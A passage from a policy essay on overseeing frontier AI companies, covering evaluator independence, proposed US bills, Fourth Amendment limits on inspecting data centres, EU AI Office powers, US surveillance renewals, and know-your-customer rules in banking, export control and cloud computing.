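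METR has personal links to OpenAI and Anthropic. It investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work for METR.

These complaints imply opposite biases. An evaluator with friends at a company may be too lenient, while one who expects AI to cause a disaster may be too severe. Neither possibility proves that a particular finding is wrong, but the links still matter. Tyler's interviews in Chicago suggest that people who doubt an official's neutrality are less willing to accept an unwelcome decision.

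Replacing everyone with such links would be hard because the field is small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, had 13 writers. By publication, one had moved to Anthropic and two to Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism. One of the report's advisers had also moved to OpenAI by then. UNSCOM faced a similar shortage of experts in 1991. Companies could reduce the problem by barring evaluators from cases that involve their recent employers and by publishing test methods so others can repeat the work.

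### Government evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a bill in November 2026 that would put public officials in AI laboratories, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Targeted News Service dates the release of the draft text to 2 December. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

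The draft would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two rival bills that rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

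Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let companies pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. That rule removes the most obvious incentive to give a favourable result, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again may still go easy on a client.

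| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the September accord | The company that hires them | The company | A board committee reviews compliance; no deadline for publication |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company may pay | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours, if there is an imminent risk |
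| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | The government | The Commerce Department, which can block a release |

Government evaluators would be the least dependent on the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing another proposed framework, noted that with about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and allied advocacy groups asked for audits that are mandatory as well as independent.

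Officials, however, would answer to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, so an administration could press evaluators to pass a company it favoured or delay one it disliked. Fixed terms for senior evaluators and published reasons for each decision would make this harder, though Bustani's dismissal shows that a fixed term alone may not protect an evaluator.

Limiting how findings are used would matter even more if officials worked on site. Evaluators would see unreleased models, which could interest intelligence agencies for their hacking abilities and rival companies for their design. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, already chairs the task force that negotiated the auditors' deadlines. Companies and foreign governments would have reason to ask what his agencies receive, though his role is not evidence of spying. The law could confine findings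 to safety decisions and require a record of everyone who reads them, with an exception for urgent dangers such as a model that helps make a biological weapon. Whether evaluators could also search premises and records without a warrant is a separate legal question.

None of the three arrangements would reassure China much, because it would have to trust either American companies' contractors or American officials. Elon Musk has suggested that laboratories in the two countries review each other's models, much as American and Soviet officers watched each other's missile plants. Curi reports that some people think this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with government oversight of laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. It would need experts from the same small field, and UNSCOM's experience suggests paying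 them directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

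## Search powers over private premises and records

A government that joins an inspection treaty promises access to buildings, most of which it does not own. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects the owners from unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause, which in a criminal case means good reason to expect evidence of a crime. American courts have held since *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Inspectors at a private plant therefore need the owner's consent, a warrant or a recognised exception.

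### Warrants without suspicion

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court sided with a San Francisco tenant who had refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The ruling also made such warrants, known as administrative warrants, easy to get. A judge could approve inspections of a whole neighbourhood without suspicion of any particular tenant, as long as the city had a reasonable standard for choosing the area, such as the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit. A companion case extended the rule to business premises.

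Congress gave workplace safety inspectors the right to enter businesses without a warrant. The owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned an inspector away, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that he could insist on a warrant. The government had argued that applying for warrants would give owners time to hide hazards. The Court expected most owners to keep consenting, and noted that an agency could obtain a warrant without telling the owner. The agency could justify the warrant by showing that it had chosen the workplace under a neutral plan.

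The main exception covers what the Court calls closely regulated industries. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a federal agent had searched a licensed gun dealer's locked storeroom without a warrant and found two illegal rifles. The Court allowed it, reasoning that guns are easy to hide and that the dealer had accepted inspection along with his licence. *New York v. Burger* (1987) extended the exception to a Brooklyn junkyard where police had found stolen cars. The U.S. Supreme Court held that owners in such industries have a weaker expectation of privacy. Even so, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions, which a federal appeals court restated in a 1995 passage reprinted by Alexi, a legal research service:

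1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulation.
2. The inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The law itself replaces the warrant, by alerting owners that inspections are likely and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

Three justices dissented in *Burger*, arguing that the law regulated junkyards far too lightly to replace a warrant. They wrote that the majority had found close regulation in "the barest of administrative schemes". New York's highest court later rejected the warrant exception under the state constitution.

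The Court was stricter about a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down the rule five to four because hotels could be punished for refusing before a neutral party had reviewed the demand. The review can be quick, according to Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records*. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, which the hotel may challenge, and can seize the register in the meantime if tampering seems likely.

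*Patel* also appeared to narrow the exception for closely regulated industries. The majority counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It excluded hotels because they pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015). Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought hotels were regulated closely enough to qualify.

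### An unannounced visit to an AI data centre

Suppose Congress let federal inspectors enter any data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips, without notice or a warrant, to count the chips and copy records of training runs. A court would first ask whether the industry is closely regulated.

The government could point out that car junkyards were also a fairly new business, and that the Supreme Court said in *Burger* this mattered little because cars themselves were new. The government would add that advanced AI poses a clearer risk to the public than a hotel does. The owner would answer that the Court also called car junkyards a new branch of an old trade that New York had regulated for years. Data centres did not grow out of a trade with that kind of history, and as of early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills to regulate frontier AI. The owner would probably win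 this argument today. A licensing law with detailed safety duties would make the government's position much stronger, because a company that took a licence would know what it had agreed to.

Both sides would probably accept that preventing an AI disaster is a substantial interest, but they would disagree about whether inspectors need to enter without a warrant. The government's best argument is the one used for the gun dealer's storeroom, that evidence could disappear before inspectors obtained a warrant. An operator can't hide thousands of chips overnight, but it can stop a training run, delete a log or copy a model elsewhere within minutes. The owner would reply that a judge can approve a visit in secret, so inspectors could get a warrant and still arrive unannounced. The law could also require operators to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Better records of this kind would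 weaken the case for entering without a warrant.

Whether the law could replace a warrant depends on how Congress wrote it. The law could name the facilities covered, require that sites be chosen by a published random method, and limit inspectors to counting hardware and copying specified logs. The owner's best objection is that a commercial data centre may hold the files of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with AI training. A power to copy "relevant records" would leave too much to the inspectors' discretion. In the junkyard case, the Court let police use what they found in a regulatory inspection to prosecute the owner, which gives companies another reason to worry. Limiting the purposes for which findings could be used would address that fear.

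Congress could avoid most of this dispute by requiring administrative warrants. If the inspection regime covered 200 data centres and inspectors drew 20 at random each year, a given site would have a 10 per cent chance of a visit each year and a 41 per cent chance over five years. A judge would only have to confirm that the inspectors had followed the inspection plan. The warrant requirement would weaken deterrence very little, and the owner would know that someone outside the agency had checked the request. For records alone, a subpoena that the owner could challenge would be enough.

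Under the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine inspection, the government applies for an administrative warrant and explains how the plant was selected. A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal warrant, which is harder to obtain because another country's accusation may rest on intelligence that it will not show to an American judge. Evidence is a bigger obstacle than time, since the convention gives the government days to bring inspectors to the site. A lower standard for challenge inspections, with the judge checking that the request is genuine and limited to one site, would probably fit the reasoning of *Camara*, though no court has decided the point.

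### What European officials can demand from an AI company

The European Union has given its officials deep access to AI models but no stated right to enter buildings to inspect them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test models. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

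Under Article 92 of the Act, officials may test a model only to fill gaps in the information a company has supplied or to investigate a systemic risk, not as a routine check. They must first consult a board of national representatives, and their request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline.

Once officials have grounds, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them request source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. They may ask for everything the company's own employees can use. They may also have the company switch off logs that would reveal how officials are testing the model. This protects the test but makes it harder for the company to check what the evaluators did, and Daley would want any inspected party to be able to check that.

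The regulation also protects companies. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must keep business secrets. A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. In an emergency, however, the Commission can keep a model off the market on initial evidence of a violation.

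In the United States, a company could ask a neutral decision-maker to review such a demand before it faced a penalty for refusing. In Europe, the Commission makes the demand itself. The company can challenge it in the EU's courts, but suing does not normally suspend the demand, so the company may have to give the Commission access to the model while the case continues.

The EU's approach also detects different things from a visit to a data centre. Access to weights reveals far more about a company's technology than a count of its chips, and it lets officials test what the model can do. But it works only on models officials know about, so it would not find a secret training run in an undeclared building. During the talks on amending the Act, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported a draft that gave officials access to companies' "premises,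 documents, employees and data" during physical inspections, as in competition law. Article 92, as amended in July 2026, still gives officials no right to enter premises to evaluate models.

The AI Office began by sending formal questions to model providers on 24 August, with extra ones for the makers of models that carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of recalls (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few people, the EU will probably use its most intrusive access powers rarely, and companies will judge them by the first few cases.

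### The phone-records programme after the leak

American surveillance law provides a longer record of how the public responds to search powers. The National Security Agency collected the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but not what people said. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court had accepted that almost everyone's records were relevant. In June 2013 the Guardian published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, had leaked.

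Officials defended the National Security Agency's surveillance programmes by saying they had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified files, examined the phone records programme separately. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a man who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 of the Patriot Act did not authorise the programme. The two dissenters thought the collection was lawful and argued that a tool could be valuable without having stopped a plot.

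Section 215 was due to expire in mid-2015, which gave critics leverage. A federal appeals court ruled in May that the bulk collection was illegal, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the act, phone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to obtain those linked to a specific search term, such as a phone number.

The narrower system did not last either. A later study by the board found that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and produced unique information only twice. The agency stopped using it in 2019. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020, and the Senate took up a renewal bill that May, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*. The two chambers never agreed on a final text after President Trump threatened a veto.

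The leak made the programme a public issue, but the lack of results probably did more to end it, because supporters could point to few benefits that justified the intrusion.

### Section 702, renewed until 2026

The leaks of 2013 also exposed surveillance under Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. The section lets agencies obtain the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. A court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant.

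The same oversight board judged this programme valuable in 2014. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Unlike the phone-records programme, which covered nearly every American household, this programme targets foreigners, who do not vote in American elections.

Each renewal also set a new expiry date. Changes to the law have usually come with a renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal permanently banned collecting messages that merely mention a target. It also wrote limits on the FBI's searches into law, including a requirement that a supervisor or lawyer approve most of them. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518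 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

Those figures suggest that internal rules can greatly reduce the use of a power, and much of the fall came before the 2024 law. But Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the FBI had failed to record all its searches. She also pointed out that the 2024 law, which included reforms, had widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

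Congress failed to renew the law in 2026 after two short extensions. In April, House Republican leaders lost votes on extensions of five years and 18 months, so Congress extended the law by ten days, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The House then passed a three-year version by 235 votes to 191. The Senate refused to take it up, and both chambers settled for another 45 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). In early June a compromise seemed possible until Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting head of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the surveillance refused to renew it under him. Further votes failed, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), and the law expired on 12 June.

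Collection under Section 702 has continued because the transition rules keep existing court approvals valid until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved another year in March, so the government has until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that companies also keep their legal protection for cooperating, and that in 2008 the court enforced a similar order to cooperate after an earlier law had expired. Senator Mark Warner warned that companies might refuse without that protection, but a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

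By November, supporters of Section 702 were rushing to renew it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before the newly elected Democratic majorities take their seats. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Privacy groups want to wait for that Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) presents a letter from 27 groups opposing the use of the defence bill to renew Section 702.

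### Do expiry dates renew consent or weaken the power?

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. In principle, this renews consent for the power, because lawmakers have to vote for it again with newer evidence. The phone-records case supports this view, since an expiry date made Congress decide what to do about a programme with almost no results, and what remained of the programme lapsed at a later expiry date.

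Congress has repeatedly voted for Section 702, but those votes are weaker evidence of consent. Restore the Fourth (2026), a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, argues that looming deadlines have often frightened lawmakers into renewing it and postponing reform. Putting an extension in the defence bill would add to the pressure, because members could oppose it only by voting against the whole military budget. Secrecy also weakens the evidence. Two senators asked in April for the court's March ruling to be published within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December. Lawmakers with clearance may know what it contains, but the public cannot judge whether they voted sensibly.

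Expiry dates can also weaken a power for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. Pulte's appointment raised a fair question about who would control the surveillance, but it gave Congress no new information about the value of the intelligence. More frequent votes create more opportunities for such concerns to end a power. Suppose a power has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each vote, regardless of earlier results. It has a 66 per cent chance of lasting 20 years if Congress votes every five years, and 35 per cent if it votes every two. Marquis (2025) notes in *Mum’s the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* that earlier renewals of Section 702 came more than five years apart. The 2024 renewal lasted two years.

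A sunset clause therefore renews consent only if lawmakers can see how officials have used the power and can change it in a separate vote. For AI inspections, that would mean a vote perhaps every five years, with an independent report on the inspections' results, secrets removed, several months before each deadline. Congress could apply this schedule to the right of entry while leaving the record-keeping duty permanent.

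If the right of entry lapsed, the United States would still owe other treaty members access that it could no longer force an owner to give, a problem that does not arise with domestic surveillance. A transition rule like the one for Section 702 would let approved inspections continue for up to a year and give the other members time to respond, but it would also reduce the pressure that makes a deadline useful.

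## Know-your-customer rules in banking and export control

Because governments can employ only a limited number of inspectors, know-your-customer (KYC) rules pass much of the work, and its cost, to private firms. These rules can affect millions of people who have done nothing wrong, so public support for them depends heavily on proportionality, the relation between the harm a rule prevents, the number of people it burdens and the evidence that it works.

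A rough version of the test compares two totals. If a harm costs society *H* a year, the rule prevents a fraction *p* of it, and *N* people each bear a cost *c*, then the rule is worth its cost when

*pH* > *Nc*.

If a crime costs $10 billion a year, a rule that costs 30 million people $20 each has to prevent 6 per cent of it to break even, while a rule that costs 300,000 people $200 each has to prevent only 0.6 per cent. The test leaves out privacy, which has no agreed price, and usually nobody has measured *p*, the share of the crime that the rule prevents.

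### How a bank becomes an inspector

American banks verify who a new customer is, work out what kind of activity to expect, watch the account and report anything suspicious to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). They also report every customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that eleven banks each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on complying with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018. Compliance took up about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at the three largest. Checking a new customer cost $15 on average, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*.

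Banks risk heavy fines for missing a criminal but are seldom penalized for suspecting an innocent customer. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports more than $1.3 billion in penalties, almost all of it imposed on TD Bank. Suppose an account earns a bank $100 a year and carries a one in 50,000 chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $200, so the bank is better off closing the account, even though the customer is almost certainly honest.

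Between 2014 and 2016, 40 of the 86 banks that served money-transfer businesses and answered a GAO survey closed at least one of those businesses' accounts over money-laundering concerns. GAO also estimated that 80 per cent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over such concerns.

Customers who lose an account blame the bank, and the cost never appears in the government's budget, so the rule is politically protected. But explanations and hearings made Tyler's respondents in Chicago willing to accept unwelcome decisions, and these customers may get neither.

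### The Bank Secrecy Act in court

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, and in 1972 the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000. Bankers and the American Civil Liberties Union sued. A lower court struck down the reporting requirement for domestic transactions, but in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the Supreme Court upheld the act six to three. Justice Powell, who joined the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

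Two years later, Powell wrote the opinion in *United States v. Miller*, the case of a man whom federal agents suspected of running an illegal whiskey still. The Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect his bank records, because they belonged to the bank and he had chosen to share the information with it. In 1978 Congress gave customers the right to be notified of many federal requests for their records, but the routine reports stayed exempt.

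The reports attracted little public anger over the next two decades. In 1972 few people handled $10,000 in cash, about $73,000 in 2023 prices. GAO's *Financial Institutions* (1981) found that investigators had not used the reports widely.

### A quarter of a million objections

In December 1998 four banking regulators proposed a formal "Know Your Customer" programme. It would have required each bank to determine who its customers were, where their money came from and what transactions were normal for them, and to report suspicious departures from that pattern.

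One of the four, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), received 254,394 comments, of which 105 were in favour. According to FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999), most came from private citizens who called the proposal an invasion of privacy. They also said it would not stop money laundering and that customers would pay for it. The banks objected to the cost and feared losing business to financial firms the rule did not cover. The Federal Reserve received another 17,000 comments, also overwhelmingly hostile. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

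The comments were not a representative sample of public opinion, because the Libertarian Party had run an online campaign that made objecting easy. BankersOnline's *Process is Everything* says that many comments rested on wrong information. But the proposal really would have had banks ask ordinary customers where their money came from. It also had almost no defenders, since the banks opposed it along with the customers they would have inspected.

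*Banking's Proposed Know Your Customer Rules* notes that regulators later imposed comparable duties on several international banks after finding possible money laundering. Those orders were more proportionate than a rule for every bank because they covered banks with a documented problem.

### What changed after September 2001

The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying customers. The House passed it by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The crisis explains most of that speed, but the new requirement also addressed several of the objections raised in 1999.

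| | 1998 proposal | Identification rules, in force from 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must learn | Identity, source of funds, normal transactions | Name, date of birth, address and an identification number, which the firm then verifies |
| Firms covered | Banks and savings institutions | Also credit unions, securities brokers and mutual funds |
| Legal basis | Regulators' existing powers, which critics disputed | A specific instruction from Congress |
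| Main purpose | Stopping money laundering | Stopping terrorism and money laundering |

Customers were already used to showing identification at a bank, and they did it only once. Questions about the source of a deposit would have felt like an accusation. With the wider coverage, banks also no longer feared losing customers to competitors.

The September 11 attacks and the narrower design came at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to public acceptance. A later rule offers a hint. In 2016, with no comparable emergency, FinCEN required banks to understand the purpose of each customer relationship and to keep monitoring it. This restored much of what regulators had withdrawn in 1999, but it caused no similar revolt. By then, software did most of the monitoring out of customers' sight. People seem to object less to what a bank infers about them than to what it asks them,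 though this tolerance is weaker than consent.

### Reports filed and reports used

Firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year. Officials searched the reports more than 63.9 million times. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, says IRS criminal investigators consulted them in 94 per cent of their cases, although only 11.7 per cent of their new investigations began with a report. The data mostly help investigators who already have a suspect.

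The FBI's figures fit badly with the political justification of 2001. Reports are linked to 47.6 per cent of its active investigations in an organised-crime drug programme, but to 15.1 per cent of those in international terrorism. A link means only that a suspect appears in a report, so neither figure shows how often a report mattered.

Firms filed about 167 million cash transaction reports from 2014 to 2023, but law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's search system, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). If the reporting threshold had kept pace with inflation, firms would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer reports each year. GAO's *Money Laundering* had already urged a reduction in the number of reports in 1994.

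Investigators reply that they cannot know in advance which report they will need. The duty to report may also deter criminals from depositing cash, even if nobody reads the reports. Raising the threshold makes the rule more proportionate only if reports on small transactions are less useful than reports on large ones. If useful reports are spread evenly across deposits of every size, cutting the number of reports by 90 per cent also removes 90 per cent of the useful ones.

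None of these figures measures *p*, the share of crime that the reports prevent. The system has lasted more than fifty years without that evidence, partly because hundreds of agencies have come to rely on the data and the people in the reports rarely learn that they were reported.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

Criminals often hide money behind shell companies, which exist only on paper, and many American states let people form one without naming its owner. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies themselves to tell FinCEN who controlled them or owned at least 25 per cent. Congress passed it in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, so few members had to defend it separately.

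The act exempted 23 kinds of organisation, mostly because another regulator already supervised them. Companies with more than 20 full-time staff, more than $5 million in annual receipts and an American office were exempt as well. The reporting duty therefore fell on about 32.6 million mostly small businesses. Owners who wilfully failed to report faced civil penalties of up to $500 a day and possible prison sentences.

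FinCEN expected companies to spend more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion complying with the act in the first two years, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, which opposes it. That is roughly four and a half hours and $900 per company. Most of the cost would have come at the start, with the benefits spread over later years.

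Those benefits never had time to appear. Lawsuits interrupted the reporting deadlines in late 2024 and early 2025. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* reports that FinCEN repeatedly paused its work on giving agencies access to the register. It was handling requests from 22 federal agencies in August 2025, but largely stopped again in December. Owners had borne the cost of registering, but investigators had produced few results to justify it.

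In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted most companies from its register of beneficial owners. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) limited the duty to report to foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. The number of companies expected to report fell from 32.6 million to about 20,000.

The Treasury argued that most small firms are legitimate and that their reports would not be useful enough to justify the burden. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) found no analysis supporting this judgement in the documents published with the rule. A year before the rule, the Treasury had called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant gap in its defences against money laundering. The exemption also lets a foreigner avoid reporting by forming an American company.

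Treasury officials answer that banks still have to ask companies about their owners. GAO points out that some transactions never pass through those banks, and that a bank asks only when a company opens an account. In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to repeat the check for every new account. The government therefore kept a lighter version of the duty on banks and dropped the one that owners felt directly.

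The Treasury made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026 and promised to delete the information Americans had already filed (Treasury Department, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October, arguing that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the act and asking the court to stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. The Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the act itself, Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports, so the law remains in force, but very few companies still have to comply with it.

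A smaller register might have survived. The Treasury could have started with new companies, or those with no employees, and published what investigators found before asking millions of shopkeepers to file. This would have caught fewer criminals at first, because they would have bought older companies to avoid the rule.

### What an exporter is supposed to notice

Exporters of sensitive goods have a narrower duty. Many American products need no licence for an ordinary foreign buyer but need one if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them in, for example, a missile programme. The regulations define "knowledge" to include "an awareness of a high probability", and officials can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately ignores the facts.

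The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of warning signs called red flags. Among them are:

- a buyer who will not say what the product is for;
- a product that does not fit the buyer's business, such as advanced computers for a small bakery;
- a buyer who turns down routine installation and training;
- an offer of cash for an expensive item that people normally buy on credit;
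- a freight company named as the final destination.

An exporter may generally rely on what the customer says unless there is a red flag, in which case the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping, refrain from the sale or ask the Bureau of Industry and Security. This is more proportionate than the bank rules because most customers never face extra questions.

Know-your-customer rules are weaker in export control because the seller has an incentive to make the sale. A bank loses little by dropping a small account, so it tends to be too suspicious, while an exporter with a $50 million order has a strong reason to accept a weak explanation from the buyer. American officials have proposed similar duties for cloud-computing firms, whose incentives resemble the exporter's.

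### End-use checks in China

BIS also checks foreign buyers itself, through visits called end-use checks, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. Its officers have no right of entry in another country, so visits in China depend on the Commerce Ministry, which arranges them under a 2004 understanding. The ministry left many requests unfulfilled. Its reluctance is easy to understand from Beijing's side, since American officials were asking to inspect Chinese firms in China with no comparable Chinese visits in return.

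When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for that buyer, and they need a signed statement about the goods before shipping even items that require no licence. Under the harsher Entity List, exporters need a licence to send a listed buyer many or all American goods, and BIS often refuses to grant one.

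On 7 October 2022, the day it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, BIS linked the Unverified List to the Entity List. A buyer would go on the Unverified List if a check had not taken place within 60 days of the request. If the buyer's government was still blocking the check 60 days later, BIS would start the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List (Akin Gump, *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*). That day, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, and removed nine whose checks had succeeded (BIS 2022).

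The first deadline for companies already on the list was 6 December 2022. A day later, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022) quoted the head of BIS, Alan Estevez, on a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry. That month BIS removed 27 organisations from the list after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. It removed 27 Chinese organisations in August 2023.

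Given the timing, the threat was the most likely cause. China's pandemic restrictions had also made visits difficult, but China was only beginning to lift them when Estevez spoke.

The policy pressured governments to cooperate by punishing companies when their government refused inspections, which gave the companies a reason to lobby for inspections. Torres Trade Law notes that a company could now end up on the Entity List without having done anything itself. That is hard to defend as fair, though companies did have a clear way off the Unverified List, and BIS removed them when checks succeeded.

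The pressure also depends on how much trade a country still has to lose. Russia blocked checks too, and in December 2022 BIS moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. Russia kept blocking the checks, but sanctions had already cut off most of the trade it could have saved by allowing them. Each new American export ban similarly leaves Chinese companies with less to lose from being put on a list.

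The policy also did little to strengthen the checks themselves. A 60-day deadline gives a dishonest buyer ample time to prepare, far more than a challenge inspection would. An officer who finds the goods in place learns only where they were that day, which is one reason some legislators want chips with built-in location verification.

BIS still added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, citing a risk that it would pass American technology to blacklisted firms such as Huawei. The reason may have been sound, but Chinese companies could conclude that admitting inspectors removes only one of several grounds for cutting off their access to American goods.

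## Reporting rules for cloud computing and AI training

An officer who finds an exported chip in the right building still doesn't know who is using it, because companies can rent computing power over the internet. Under this arrangement, known as infrastructure as a service, a customer pays for time on someone else's servers and runs its own software on them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American firms that sell this service to follow a know-your-customer rule and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

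The proposal grew out of two presidential orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. It sought identity checks to counter foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack and abandoned them before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed Commerce to require reports when foreign customers carried out large AI training runs. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

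### What cloud providers would have had to do

Commerce set out the duties in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). An American provider would have had to:

1. collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses;
2. work out from these which customers were foreign, or had a foreign owner with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the business;
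3. verify the identity of those foreigners, and decide when to refuse or close an account it could not verify;
4. keep the records for two years after the account closed or anyone last used it;
5. certify to Commerce each year that its programme was up to date, and report how often verification had failed.

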